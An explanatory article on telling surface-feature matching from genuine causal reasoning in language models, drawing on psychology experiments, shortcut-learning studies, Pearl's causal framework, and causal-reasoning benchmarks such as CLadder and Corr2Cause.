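# Surface features and causal reasoning in language model analysis: how to tell which one an answer rests on

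## What surface features and causal structure are

A language model is a computer program that learns from a very large body of text to predict which words come next. These programs now answer questions, explain their answers and advise people on medicine, business and public policy. Many of the questions are about causes, such as whether a job-training scheme gets people into work or why sales fell after a price rise. A model may answer such a question correctly because it has worked out what affects what in the case at hand, or because the wording resembles text from its training and the answer that usually goes with such wording happens to be right.

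A *surface feature* is a property of a problem's presentation (its words, names, order, format, or likeness to a familiar story) that does not determine the right answer. *Causal structure* is which things in a situation affect which others, and how. *Causal knowledge* consists of remembered facts about causes, such as that smoking causes cancer, while *causal reasoning* is working out an effect from the causal structure and data given in a problem, regardless of the names used. A model with extensive causal knowledge can still go wrong when the names are unfamiliar or the stated structure contradicts that knowledge.

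### How novices and experts sort physics problems

Psychologists drew a similar distinction long before language models existed. In *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices*, Chi, Feltovich and Glaser (1981) asked eight advanced doctoral students in physics and eight undergraduates who had just finished a semester of mechanics to sort 24 textbook mechanics problems, each typed on a card, by how they would solve them. They had no pencil and paper, so they couldn't work out the solutions. Both groups made about the same number of piles (8.4 on average for the doctoral students, 8.6 for the undergraduates), and both nearly reproduced their piles on a second try. The doctoral students took 18 minutes on the first sort, while the undergraduates took 12.

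Novices and experts grouped the physics problems differently. All eight novices put together two problems about rotating discs, and seven of the eight paired two problems about blocks on an inclined plane. Six of the eight experts paired two problems that look nothing alike but can both be solved with the conservation of energy, and six paired two that call for Newton's second law. Chi and colleagues call the objects, physics terms and physical arrangement in a problem its "surface structure", and the law that governs its solution its "deep structure".

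The researchers then wrote 20 new problems in which the same objects appeared in problems governed by different physical laws, including a pair identical except for the final question. One novice, whose sorting they print in full, grouped the problems entirely by their objects. He also made a pile labelled "Conservation of Energy" from two problems that mention energy but are solved using conservation of momentum. The researchers had included these two to catch that mistake. A physics professor departed from the intended principle on only one problem.

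Experts also use surface features. In a separate exercise, novices and experts (graduate students) circled the words that helped them judge a problem's difficulty. The experts' words were almost always a subset of the novices', but the experts inferred more from them. From a phrase about something starting and eventually stopping, an expert would infer a "before and after" situation, which the problem never mentions and which points to a conservation law.

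These samples were small, and the contrast between the groups may be less clear than it looks. In *Categorization of Mechanics Problems by Students in Large Introductory Physics Courses*, Mason and Singh ran the exercise in three introductory classes, using some of the original problems, and reported findings that contrast with those of 1981. Their *Assessing expertise in introductory physics using categorization task* treats sorting by principle as one of several proxies for expertise. The design of the planted energy problems still applies directly to language models, because a familiar term suggests a different answer from the one the correct principle gives.

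### Clever Hans and shortcut learning

In Berlin in the early 1900s, a horse called Hans seemed to do arithmetic, read, and keep track of the calendar, tapping out its answers with a hoof. A commission investigated in 1904 and found no trickery. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then changed the conditions one at a time. He reports in *Clever Hans* that the horse correctly tapped the number on a card in 98% of 42 tests when the questioner knew it, and in 8% of 49 tests when nobody present did. To test addition, the owner, Wilhelm von Osten, whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could know the sum. Hans got 3 of 31 right, compared with 29 of 31 when the questioners knew the total. With large blinders on, the horse was right 89% of the time when it could see the questioner and 6% when it could not. Hans was responding to a slight upward jerk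 of the head that questioners made unintentionally as the taps reached the right number.

In an earlier round of tests with smaller blinders, nobody could say whether Hans had managed to peek in 39 of the 108 tests, and he answered 72% of those 39 correctly. Von Osten counted these doubtful cases as "not seen", which made it appear that Hans needed no visual cue. A control that removes the cue only some of the time can therefore end up supporting the ability in doubt.

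*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) groups several older terms, including "Clever Hans effect", under the name shortcut learning. A *shortcut* is a rule that gives right answers on a test without the ability the test is meant to measure. The paper's toy example uses pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. A small neural network learned to tell them apart and did well on new pictures with the same layout. Its performance fell to random guessing when the researchers broke the link between shape and position, because it had learned the positions. At least three rules would have passed the first test: go by shape, go by position, or count white pixels (the moons were smaller). Telling these rules apart requires test pictures that differ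 systematically from the training pictures, which machine learning researchers call out-of-distribution data.

The same thing happens outside toy examples. Image classifiers have failed to recognise cows that were not standing on grass. A system for detecting pneumonia in X-rays did well at the hospitals that supplied its training scans and surprisingly badly elsewhere. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and based its predictions largely on that hospital's pneumonia rate.

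For language, an influential early demonstration was *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019), which studied natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge", and a program can get this right with the crude rule of accepting any second sentence whose words all occur in the first. But the same rule wrongly accepts "The actor paid the judge" when the first sentence is "The actor was paid by the judge". Two narrower rules also fail. One accepts any unbroken stretch of the first sentence, so it infers "The actor danced" from "The doctor near the actor danced". The other accepts any complete clause in the first sentence, so it infers "The artist slept" from "If the artist slept, the actor ran".

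Their test set, HANS, has 30,000 sentence pairs, half of which fit these rules and half of which break them. Four systems, including BERT, then a state-of-the-art model, had all scored well on the standard test. On HANS, they were nearly perfect where the rules give the right answer, but mostly scored below 10% where the rules give the wrong one. Guessing would have scored about 50%, so the systems were not guessing. BERT and its scores are long obsolete, but the design has lasted. Researchers find a rule that would explain the good results, then write questions on which using the rule and using the ability would lead to different answers.

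### One table, two opposite answers

With stars and moons, anyone can see the right answer by looking at the picture. Causal questions are harder in one respect, because even complete and accurate data can leave the answer open. In an invented example, 1,000 people take part in a job-training programme and 1,000 do not. Some of these 2,000 people are long-term unemployed, and the others are recently unemployed.

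| | Participants who found work | Non-participants who found work |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term unemployed | 240 of 800 (30%) | 40 of 200 (20%) |
| Recently unemployed | 140 of 200 (70%) | 480 of 800 (60%) |
| Everyone | 380 of 1,000 (38%) | 520 of 1,000 (52%) |

Participants did better than non-participants by 10 points in each group but worse by 14 points overall. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. It occurs because 80% of the participants come from the group with poor prospects, compared with 20% of the non-participants. The relevant quantity is the *average treatment effect*, the difference between the share of people who would find work if everyone took part and the share who would if no one did.

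Suppose first that each person's group was already settled before the programme began, and that caseworkers steered the long-term unemployed towards it. The group then affects both who takes part and who finds work. Such a common cause of the supposed cause and the outcome is a *confounder*, and it makes the raw comparison misleading. If it is the only one, the remedy is to compare like with like and weight each group by its share of the whole population, here one half each:

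- everyone takes part: 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 70% = 50%
- no one takes part: 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 60% = 40%

The programme raises employment by 10 points.

The same numbers could also come from a different process, in which the agency picks participants by lottery and records each person's group some months later, when the course ends. The course is long, and people on it put off looking for jobs, so most of them have become long-term unemployed by then. The group is now a *mediator*, a variable through which the cause affects the outcome. Because of the lottery, participants and non-participants were alike at the start, so the raw comparison gives the effect, which is 38% minus 52%, or −14 points. Splitting the table by group would hide part of the harm, because it would compare participants who became long-term unemployed with non-participants who became so without any course to delay them.

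The gap of −14 is the sum of +10, the difference within each group, and −24, which comes from the columns' different make-up (60 percentage points more long-term unemployed, times a 40-point gap in chances between them and the others). In the first story, the −24 is bias from the way caseworkers chose people, but in the second, the programme caused it, so it is part of the effect.

No statistical test on these three variables can distinguish between the stories, because any data that one of these two structures generates could also have come from the other, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021). *Understanding Simpson's Paradox* (2013), by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, gives the example of a drug after which men and women each recover less often, by 10 points, though patients as a whole recover more often. The split table gives the right answer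 when the third variable is gender, which the drug does not change, and the combined table does when the third variable is blood pressure that the drug affects. Someone who remembers only the gender version and has concluded "always split the table" has a shortcut that gives +10 for both stories about the training programme.

### Colliders, and why timing does not settle it

A third kind of variable, the *collider*, is a common effect of two things, and selecting on it can create a false association between them. Because of colliders, splitting by anything that came before the treatment and nothing that came after is not a reliable rule. Pearl illustrates the false association with two independent coin tosses. Once a witness reports that at least one coin landed tails, a head on the first means a tail on the second. The same can happen with the training programme if a follow-up survey reaches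 only people who took part or found a job. Every non-participant in that survey has a job, so the programme looks harmful, with 38% of participants employed against 100% of non-participants.

A collider can also precede the treatment. For example, a person's district might affect both how the local office classifies them and whether it offers them the programme, while poor health affects both their classification and their chances of finding work. If the classification itself affects nothing, the raw rates correctly show the programme's effect on finding work. Comparing people within each class would distort the result, even though the classification came before the programme, because district and health both affect the classification and so become correlated within each class.

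Pearl's general rule, the back-door criterion, covers all these cases. Draw an arrow from each cause to its effect. A set of variables is safe to adjust for if the treatment affects none of them and if together they block every path between treatment and outcome that begins with an arrow into the treatment. Adjusting for a confounder blocks a path. A collider blocks one already, until somebody adjusts for it. When a set Z passes, the effect follows from the formula behind the +10 above:

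P(Y | do(X)) = Σ P(Y | X, Z) × P(Z), summed over the values of Z.

The expression do(X) stands for an *intervention*, setting a variable from outside as opposed to observing its value.

### Association, intervention and counterfactual

Behind the arrows stands a more exact object, the *structural causal model*, a set of equations saying how its causes and chance produce each variable. In the definition that Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2021), in *On Pearl’s Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, give, it has four parts: background variables U that come from outside the model, the variables V that the model explains, one function for each variable in V, and a probability distribution over U. For the training programme, with G for group, T for taking part and W for finding work, the two stories look like this:

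- confounder: G ← f(U₁), T ← f(G, U₂), W ← f(T, G, U₃)
- mediator: T ← f(U₂), G ← f(T, U₁), W ← f(T, G, U₃)

Each f is a different function. An intervention on T replaces its equation with a fixed value and leaves the other equations unchanged. Changing T this way changes G in the second model but not in the first.

Bareinboim and colleagues give a smaller example with two dice, where X is their sum and Y their difference. The chance that Y is zero is 1 in 6. Someone who observes that X is 2 knows that both dice show a one, so Y must be zero. But setting X to 2, as if writing "2" on the scoresheet whatever the dice show, doesn't change the dice, so the chance that Y is zero stays at 1 in 6. Observing X therefore changes what one should believe about Y, even though setting X has no effect on Y.

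Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels, which CLadder and other later test sets for language models adopted. *Association* is about what to expect after observing something, such as how likely a participant is to have found work. *Intervention* is about what would happen if someone acted, such as how many people would find work if the agency enrolled everybody. A *counterfactual* is about what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different, such as whether a participant who found a job would have found it if she had not taken part.

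Answering a third-level question takes more information than answering a second-level one. In the confounder example, 30% of the long-term unemployed find work with the programme and 20% without it. The programme may have helped one person in ten and harmed no one, or it may have helped three in ten and kept a different two in ten from finding jobs they would otherwise have found. Both possibilities produce the same percentages, so even a perfect randomised trial could not tell them apart. For a long-term unemployed participant who found work, the probability that she would not have done so without the programme therefore lies anywhere between one third and certainty. Bareinboim and colleagues prove more generally that, for almost all structural causal models, data from one level leave questions at higher levels open unless we add assumptions about the causal structure.

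Those assumptions are usually conveyed by the wording of a problem, so a variable's name can be more than a surface feature. A reader who sees "gender" in a drug trial knows that pills do not change it, and uses that knowledge to decide which table to read. If the variable is called "Q" and nothing more is said, the problem may no longer have a definite answer. If the problem states that Q came first and affects both treatment and recovery, the name is only a surface feature and should not affect the answer. *The Illusion of Causality in LLMs* (Akiba, 2026) reports a pilot that gave one language model identical numbers under meaningful labels and under codes. The model reliably picked the correct causal structure with the meaningful labels but often missed it with the codes, which shows that it relied on the labels. Whether it was wrong to do so depends on how much of the structure could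 still be determined from the coded version.

### What predicting text rewards

Training adjusts a language model to better predict the next word. For example, the next word after "After frost destroyed the coffee harvest, the price of coffee" is probably "rose". A model can predict this because "rose" often follows "price" in stories about bad harvests, or because it has some internal representation of supply, demand and price. Training rewards both methods equally when they give the same prediction. Their predictions differ only in unusual passages, such as one about a country where the government had frozen the price. How strongly training favours the second method depends on how often such passages occur and how easily the model can handle them by learning another word association, such as "stayed" following "frozen".

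Models may also learn some real causal structure, because text contains far more than passive observations. Experiment write-ups, repair manuals, accident investigations and worked statistics problems all describe interventions and state what caused what. The theorem about the three levels therefore does not show that a model trained on text must stay at the lowest one, since its training data includes causal assumptions. A procedure that computes the result is also more useful than a memory of similar problems for predicting the last line of a worked problem with new numbers. Researchers disagree about whether what models learn in this way counts as causal reasoning.

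The HANS experiments give some indirect evidence of both outcomes in one system. The evidence is indirect because the last stage of BERT's training had it label sentence pairs, not predict words. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 examples in that stage's training set that supported the word-overlap rule and 261 that contradicted it. Of the 261, 133 had a negation in the first sentence but not the second, so a second crude rule could account for them. Yet BERT had learned a good deal of grammar that its HANS answers did not rest on. It did well on tests of subject–verb agreement, which require telling a subject from an object, but scored 0% on HANS pairs that merely swap the two. McCoy and colleagues attribute much, but not all, of this failure to the training data, because a system built around parse trees did better than two of its rivals on some of the same HANS cases after the same training.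 When they added examples like those in HANS to the training set, the failures became less severe.

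## Deciding what would count as causal reasoning

Someone who says that a language model reasons about causes may mean any of three things. The first is that the model knows causal facts, such as that altitude affects temperature and not the reverse. The second is that it can work out an effect from a causal structure described in the question, even an unfamiliar one. The third is that it does this reliably, whatever names, order or story the question uses. Each claim needs a different test, so a tester has to choose the claim before choosing the questions.

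| Claim | Example of a test | What would count against the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Ask whether altitude affects temperature or temperature affects altitude | Wrong answers about well-documented causes |
| Derivation | Give the job-training table, state that people's groups were settled before the programme and affected who joined, and ask for its effect | Any answer but +10 points, or the same answer once the lottery story replaces this one |
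| Reliability | Put one problem in ten different wordings | Answers that change with the wording |

*Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) makes nearly the same distinction between knowledge and derivation. Its "level-1" reasoning retrieves causal knowledge from the model's parameters or from the text of the question, while "level-2" reasoning deduces causal knowledge that may be new. Level 2 is not always better, according to the paper. A model asked whether smoking causes cancer only needs to recall the answer correctly.

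Reliability needs a numerical measure as well as a definition. Song, Han and Goodman (2026), in *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, separate outright failure from performance that looks adequate but is unstable when the question changes slightly. An average score can hide that instability. If a model gets 90% of questions right and its errors fall at random, then on problems worded ten ways each it will average 90% but answer all ten wordings correctly for only about 35% of the problems (0.9^10).

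### The dispute of 2023

People still argue over positions that took shape in 2023, when the models being studied were ones that are now obsolete. In *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models*, Kıcıman, Ness and colleagues reported high scores on counterfactual questions and on naming which of two things causes the other. The naming task used the Tübingen cause–effect pairs, a collection of 108 pairs such as altitude and temperature. The collection includes measurements from which an algorithm can try to infer the direction of cause, but the language models received only the names.

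Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023) replied in *Causal Parrots* that models succeed on such questions by reciting causal facts stated in their training text. They started from the theorem about Pearl's three levels and asked how a model trained on text could get any question about interventions right. Anyone can infer that altitude lowers temperature by taking measurements on many mountains, but an encyclopedia states this fact, and a model can learn the sentence.

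Zečević and colleagues formalized the idea with what they call a meta structural causal model, whose ordinary observational data contain the answers to questions about interventions in another model. Their example is the correlation of 0.79 between a country's chocolate consumption and its Nobel laureates per head, which national wealth plausibly explains. In a toy version, wealth and two other factors are fair coin tosses. Chocolate consumption is high if wealth and one of these factors both come up heads, and the number of laureates is high if wealth and the other factor do. The chance of many laureates is then one in four. Someone who only reads a description of the causal graph can see that no arrow runs from chocolate to laureates and conclude that forcing everyone to eat chocolate would leave the chance at one in four. Zečević and colleagues conjecture that whenever a language model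 answers a causal question correctly, it does so only because the fact occurred in its training text and repeating it suited the training objective.

They did not prove this. A proof would require identifying what generated the causal statements in the training data and showing that those statements are the best answers by the training objective, both of which they consider infeasible or close to it. They tested only whether models give correct causal answers. One test had 20 questions about chains (A causes B, B causes C, does A cause C?). The chains had up to ten variables, and some questions shuffled the statements or used random letters. GPT-3 got 45% right, the Luminous model 50%, and GPT-4 100%. Luminous rose to 75% with worked examples in the prompt, but the examples had pushed it towards giving one answer to everything, and always answering "yes" would also have scored 75%.

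GPT-4's perfect score may partly reflect contamination, because an earlier version of the paper was already public when OpenAI trained the model. Another result is harder to reconcile with the conjecture. In a further set of chains, some variables had the invented names "Quab", "Blaong" and "Wahrg", and GPT-4 answered all six of those questions correctly without worked examples. Its training text is unlikely to have stated the causes of wahrg. At least for a rule this simple, the derivation claim asserts that the model applies a general pattern to new cases. The claim would therefore hold even if GPT-4 had seen the pattern "A causes B, B causes C" countless times and filled in the new words. However, this result rests on only six yes-or-no questions.

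Zečević and colleagues had two objections to the Tübingen pairs. The first was that the collection's creators do not guarantee every answer, and that some pairs are odd, such as the week of measurement and the protein content of cows' milk. Doubtful answers make a score less informative, but they do not explain why it is high. The second, more damaging objection is that a model can get the pairs right by recall, since it never sees the measurements. High scores on the pairs therefore support the knowledge claim and have little bearing on the other two.

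In 2023, Zečević and colleagues asked language models about every pair of variables in six small causal graphs, using five phrasings such as "Does X cause Y?" and "Are X and Y causally related?" Even GPT-3's causal knowledge was unsteady, since the graph its answers implied changed markedly with the phrasing. In one of the graphs, an earthquake can set off an alarm, which prompts two neighbours to phone. GPT-4 responded that it had no information about these particular people and could not tell whether they would call. The researchers left that graph out of GPT-4's scores because they had no clear way to mark such answers. A tester should decide beforehand whether "not enough information" can be a correct answer. It arguably was here, because the question named the neighbours without describing the alarm arrangement.

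Zhang, Bauer and colleagues (2023) took a position between the two camps in *Understanding Causality with Large Language Models*. They thought models could answer questions from existing causal knowledge, like a combined panel of experts, but could not yet discover new causal knowledge satisfactorily or support high-stakes decisions that demand precision.

### Novelty, and the appearance of reasoning

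Some researchers have since proposed robustness to novelty as the criterion. Drawing on theories of how children learn about causes, Akiba argues that genuine causal understanding should depend on how variables relate under given conditions, not on how familiar they sound. In the pilot with coded labels, the model's clearest errors came where the overall association was misleading, as in the job-training table, but its explanations still sounded coherent at each step. Robustness to novelty is a sensible criterion for derivation, as long as the coded version still has a definite answer.

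*Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?* (2025) reports a test with health stories in which the supposed cause made no difference. For instance, if 15 of 20 patients recover with a remedy and 15 of 20 recover without it, the data give no reason to credit the remedy. The models' answers varied widely, and the paper concludes that they replicate causal language without understanding it. The variation is good evidence that the models are unreliable, but weaker evidence that they lack understanding, since people also see causes in such data, a tendency psychologists call the illusion of causality.

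Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025), in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, hold that models produce only the appearance of reasoning. They are concerned with abduction, inference from an effect to a cause that would explain it, as when someone sees a wet lawn and supposes that it rained. In one of their examples, a user asks why a car might not start on a cold morning, and the model suggests a weak battery or thickened oil and settles on the battery. On their account, the model has absorbed many explanations of car trouble and strings together probable sentences about it, with no means of checking the battery. (A mechanic on the telephone could not check it either, though a mechanic could ask to see the car.)

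Floridi and colleagues respond to the objection that models sometimes outperform people by saying that a model may resemble a student who has seen many worked solutions, matches new problems to them, and fails when the format changes slightly. Researchers can test that. Another of their arguments, which can't be tested in the same way, is that reasoning models still generate text one piece at a time by predicting what comes next, even when they produce intermediate steps. This is true, but it leaves open what computation selects each piece. If nothing a text-predicting system did could ever count as reasoning, no experiment would bear on the matter, and the disagreement would be about how to use the word "reasoning".

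### People make similar mistakes

Much of the case against models depends on the unstated assumption that a real reasoner who solves one version of a problem would also solve another with the same structure. When a model solves only one, critics conclude that it was matching patterns. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, tested people and models on the same questions to see whether people meet that standard.

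They gave 142 people and 46 language models very short everyday stories, each with a missing word and two options for filling the gap. In one, Ali turns on a stove with a pot of soup on it, and the soup gets either "warmer" or "colder". The 433 questions fell into 11 categories. Some concerned changes in an object's state or position, including cases where the action changes nothing, and others concerned directions, either by compass or relative to a person. Every category included questions about the outcome and about the cause.

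People got 71% right. The best of the 42 models with openly available weights (Gemma 4 31B) did about as well, while GPT-5.2 got 87% and DeepSeek-R1 got 90%. Changing a single word often had a large effect on both people and models. Both did well when the soup was on the stove, but when it was on the table, they often chose "warmer" even though the stove could not heat it. Overall, people got 92% right when the action changed an object's state and 79% when it did not. For changes of position, the figures were 88% and 70%.

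People's answers also varied with details that had no bearing on the correct answer. If Chicago is north of Ali and Ali turns around, Chicago is still north of Ali, and the same is true of a nearby painting. People got 64% of such compass questions right for distant places and 58% for nearby objects. In a follow-up set, 79% of people chose "colder" for coffee left on the table while Ali turned on the stove, but fewer than 1% did for stew. Gemma 4 12B, the model whose answers best matched people's, got only 61% right, but its performance across the categories and question types correlated at 0.89 with theirs. DeepSeek-R1 tended to write longer reasoning traces for the questions that people found harder.

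Studdiford and Lupyan ran the test on a second group of 70 people and later repeated questions that participants had got wrong. People tended to make the same mistakes again and wrote justifications for them, so carelessness does not explain the errors. Some of these answers may be fair readings of an ambiguous story, since a storyteller who mentions a stove usually has a reason to. That could justify answering "warmer" for soup on a table, but it does not explain why the results for coffee and stew differed so much.

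The researchers then looked for the source of the human-like pattern in the open models' attention heads, the components that carry information between positions in the text. (The paper often calls them neurons.) For each question, they wrote three variants that changed the right answer, for example by replacing north with south, and three that did not, for example by replacing a painting with a mountain. While the model processed the original question, they replaced one head's activity with its activity on a variant and measured how much this shifted the model's preference for the right answer. They classed a head as structure-sensitive if the answer-changing variants had more effect, and as content-sensitive if the other variants did.

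Next they switched off growing numbers of heads of each kind. In Gemma 4 12B, the resemblance to human answers fell quickly when they switched off content-sensitive heads. Switching off structure-sensitive heads reduced it less than switching off the same number of heads at random. The pattern held across the 15 models whose results they combined, and switching off content-sensitive heads also reduced accuracy more. The activity of content-sensitive heads was a better predictor of which questions people would get wrong than the activity of structure-sensitive heads.

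When irrelevant content changes a model's answer and makes it wrong, the answer did not rest on the causal structure alone, but the error does not show that the model can never use that structure. Critics often conclude from such errors that the model does not reason. By that argument, the people who got the coffee right and the stew wrong do not reason either, which few would accept. Psychologists distinguish competence, what someone is able to do, from performance on a given occasion, and the same people could presumably recognise, on reflection, that a stove does not heat a pot on a table.

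Studdiford and Lupyan could switch off attention heads in models but not in people, so their evidence for a shared mechanism comes only from the models. Their main measure was resemblance to people rather than accuracy. They also could not inspect the internals of the best-performing models, which resembled people less because they avoided common human mistakes. They suspect that these models also match patterns, but with abstractions better suited to the task, and the experiment does not settle whether they do. A human baseline also does not make an error harmless, since a wrong forecast of a policy's effect does the same harm whether or not people would have made it too.

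### The same collider questions for people and models

People also make mistakes when the causal structure is explicit. Suppose a switch controls a heater, which warms a room. The heater is the mediator, and once we know it is on, knowing the switch's position doesn't help us predict the room's temperature. *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which Ambuehl and Thysen paid participants for choosing which of two causal models fitted some data. About two thirds consistently chose correctly when the choice required recognizing that fixing a mediator blocks the cause's influence. In other experiments, people judged the effect more likely when the original cause was present, even though they had read that the mediator's value was fixed.

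Colliders, in which two causes share an effect, allow a closer comparison. Dettki, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?*, gave four models the questions that 48 undergraduates had answered in an earlier study. In one story, high urbanisation and low interest in religion each cause high social mobility. The task was to rate from 0 to 100 how likely one of these was, given information about the others. While mobility is unknown, learning that a society is urbanised should not change the estimate for low interest in religion, because the causes are independent. If mobility is known to be high, learning that the society is urbanised should make low interest in religion less likely, since urbanisation already accounts for the mobility. Psychologists call this *explaining away*.

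How much explaining away is correct depends on assumptions that the stories leave out. Later work by the same group uses this formula for the chance of the effect E:

P(E | C₁, C₂) = 1 − (1 − b)(1 − m₁)^C₁ (1 − m₂)^C₂

C₁ and C₂ are each 1 if that cause is present and 0 if not, m₁ and m₂ are the strengths of the causes, and b is the chance that something unmentioned produces the effect. Suppose that each cause is present half the time and has a strength of 0.8, and that b is 0.1. Given the effect, the probability of one cause is 89% if the other is absent and 54% if the other is present, a drop of 35 points. If the strengths and b are all 0.5, the figures are 60% and 54%, a drop of only 6 points.

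The undergraduates' estimates dropped by about 9 points. Such weak explaining away could be roughly right for someone who assumes that many other things affect social mobility, although psychologists usually describe it as a bias. The undergraduates also treated one cause as a sign of the other when the effect was unknown, which is harder to defend.

Of the four models, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus explained away more strongly than people did, while GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro instead treated one cause as evidence for the other. The models also relied on the variables' names more than people did. The stories gave no reason to think one cause was stronger, but in equations fitted to the answers, the strengths of the two causes differed by at least 0.45 for every model, compared with 0.12 for the average person.

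Newer models follow the stated structure more strictly. *Causal Strengths and Leaky Beliefs* (Dettki, 2025) found explaining away in 27 of 30 models and model settings. In 24 of those, the effect was stronger than in humans, and OpenAI's o3 kept the two causes fully independent. Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026) tested more than 20 models in *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* and found no significant difference between the weather, economics and sociology stories. They also replaced the variables' names with random ten-character strings and inserted irrelevant sentences. Gemini 2.5 Pro reasoned in almost the same way throughout, but the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was much less consistent unless the prompt told it to think step by step.

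This is good evidence that Gemini 2.5 Pro derived its answers, and that it does so reliably within one simple structure. It does not show that the model reasons better than people. The undergraduates never saw the random strings or the irrelevant sentences, and they answered with a slider that started at 50, which may have pulled their ratings towards the middle. The instructions also did not specify whether to consider unmentioned causes. Most of the models gave such causes little weight, which suits a closed puzzle but could mislead someone forecasting the effects of a real policy.

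### What the mathematical results rule out

Language models proved major open theorems in 2026. In May, a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved a famous research problem in a single attempt, according to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026). A model cannot recite a proof that nobody has written, and a proof is valid only if each step follows from what came before. Models can therefore do more than repeat what they have read, and they can sustain a long chain of inference. Floridi and colleagues wrote in 2025 that a language model "proves nothing" and does not follow the rules of logic. The first claim is no longer true, and the second is hard to maintain. The theorems do not refute the parrot conjecture, which concerns only causal questions, but they remove much of the reason to expect it to hold.

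Some narrower claims still hold. A model that can carry out a derivation may still give a familiar answer when the wording suggests it, as people did with the stew. Mathematical problems also usually state their premises, whereas in many causal problems the hard part is deciding which premises hold. Someone who wrongly assumes that the job-training agency used a lottery can calculate an effect of −14 points without making a mistake in the arithmetic. Mathematicians and proof-checking software can examine every line of a proof, but nobody can observe what would have happened to the same participants without the programme. If a model takes its causal premises from text, as Zečević and colleagues argued, it can take false ones as easily as true ones.

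## Choosing a causal reasoning benchmark

A benchmark is a set of test questions, or a program that generates them, together with a rule for marking the answers. Benchmarks that claim to test causal reasoning test quite different things. *METER* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) sorts them by what an answer has to rest on. *Commonsense* items, such as what happens when someone drops a glass, draw on knowledge the model already has. *Formal* items state some facts about a system and leave the model to apply the rules of causal inference. *Contextual* items include a passage of text, and the right answer has to come from it. In other benchmarks, the model has to analyse a table of data or write out the causal mechanism itself.

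Commonsense items test the knowledge claim, and the other kinds test the derivation claim to different degrees. Any of them can test reliability if the tester words the same problem in several ways.

### From a causal graph to a yes/no question

CLadder, which Zhijing Jin and colleagues released in 2023, is among the most widely used formal benchmarks. It is a program that generates questions whose answers follow from Pearl's theory. *RE-IMAGINE* (2025) lists the parts of an item as a causal graph, a query, a procedure that computes the answer, and a template that puts the problem into English. An invented item shows how they fit together:

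1. The program picks a causal graph. Here, fertiliser affects both pests and the harvest, and pests affect the harvest.
2. It picks probabilities. Pests strike 20% of unfertilised fields and 60% of fertilised ones. Without fertiliser, the harvest is good in 70% of fields that have no pests and 30% of fields that have them. With fertiliser, the figures are 90% and 50%.
3. It picks one of ten query types, which range from simple probabilities to counterfactuals. Here it is the *natural indirect effect*, the part of the fertiliser's effect that goes through pests.
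4. It computes the answer from the graph and the probabilities.
5. It fills in a template that describes the graph, gives the probabilities and ends with a question, such as "Does fertiliser make a good harvest more likely through its effect on pests?"

The indirect effect is the change in harvests if fields stayed unfertilised but had as many pests as fertilised ones:

(0.6 − 0.2) × (0.3 − 0.7) = −0.16

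The fertiliser therefore lowers the chance of a good harvest by 16 percentage points through its effect on pests, so the right answer is "no". A model that only compared fertilised and unfertilised fields would say "yes", because 66% of fertilised fields have a good harvest and only 62% of unfertilised fields do.

The sample sets that came with CLadder contain 41,748 questions. Some use nonsense words for the variables, and others describe relations that defy common sense. Marking is simple, but a random guess is right half the time.

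OpenAI's text-davinci models did only slightly better than guessing in the original 2023 evaluation. Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, generated 9,866 new questions and tried them on a range of models, including two from 2023:

| Model | Answering directly | With medium reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 55.5% | – |
| GPT-4 (June 2023 version) | 71.0% | – |
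| GPT-5.2 | 76.3% | 91.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.4% | 94.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84.4% | 93.5% |

Letting a model reason before it answers helped more than moving to a newer model. The averages also obscure some models' weaker results on questions about the false associations that colliders create. GPT-5.5 with reasoning got 94.5% of these questions right, but GPT-5.6 Sol got 70% and GPT-5.2 got 59%.

Scores above 90% on CLadder are not strong evidence that a model derives its answers, because a simple classifier that Clarke and colleagues trained on superficial features of the questions got 87%. CLadder also gives the model its premises, including a description of the causal graph, so it doesn't test whether a model can work out which variables are confounders.

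### From stated correlations to causes

*Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2023) presents the benchmark Corr2Cause. The model reads which variables correlate and which are independent, then judges whether a causal hypothesis must be true, without being given the causal graph.

Suppose A and B each correlate with C but are independent of each other. If these three variables are the whole system, "A directly causes C" must be true. C must be the common effect of A and B, because any other arrangement, such as C causing both, would make A and B correlate. Now suppose all three variables correlate, but A and C are independent given B. Three structures fit this pattern: A causes B, which causes C; C causes B, which causes A; or B causes both A and C. "A directly causes B" is true only in the first, so it does not follow.

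The program that builds Corr2Cause works the same way on a larger scale. It lists the distinct graphs with two to six variables, groups those that imply the same correlations, and marks a hypothesis valid only if it holds in every graph in the group. Jin and colleagues produced 207,972 items this way and set aside 1,162 for testing.

About 85% of the test answers are "no", which makes accuracy a poor measure. A model that always said "no" would score 85%. The researchers therefore used the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of accepted hypotheses that are valid) and recall (the share of valid hypotheses that the model accepts):

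F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Always saying "no" gives an F1 of 0, and tossing a coin gives about 20%. GPT-4 scored 29%, with a precision of 21% and a recall of 48%. The best of the 17 models, a version of the small model BART adapted for natural language inference, scored 33%.

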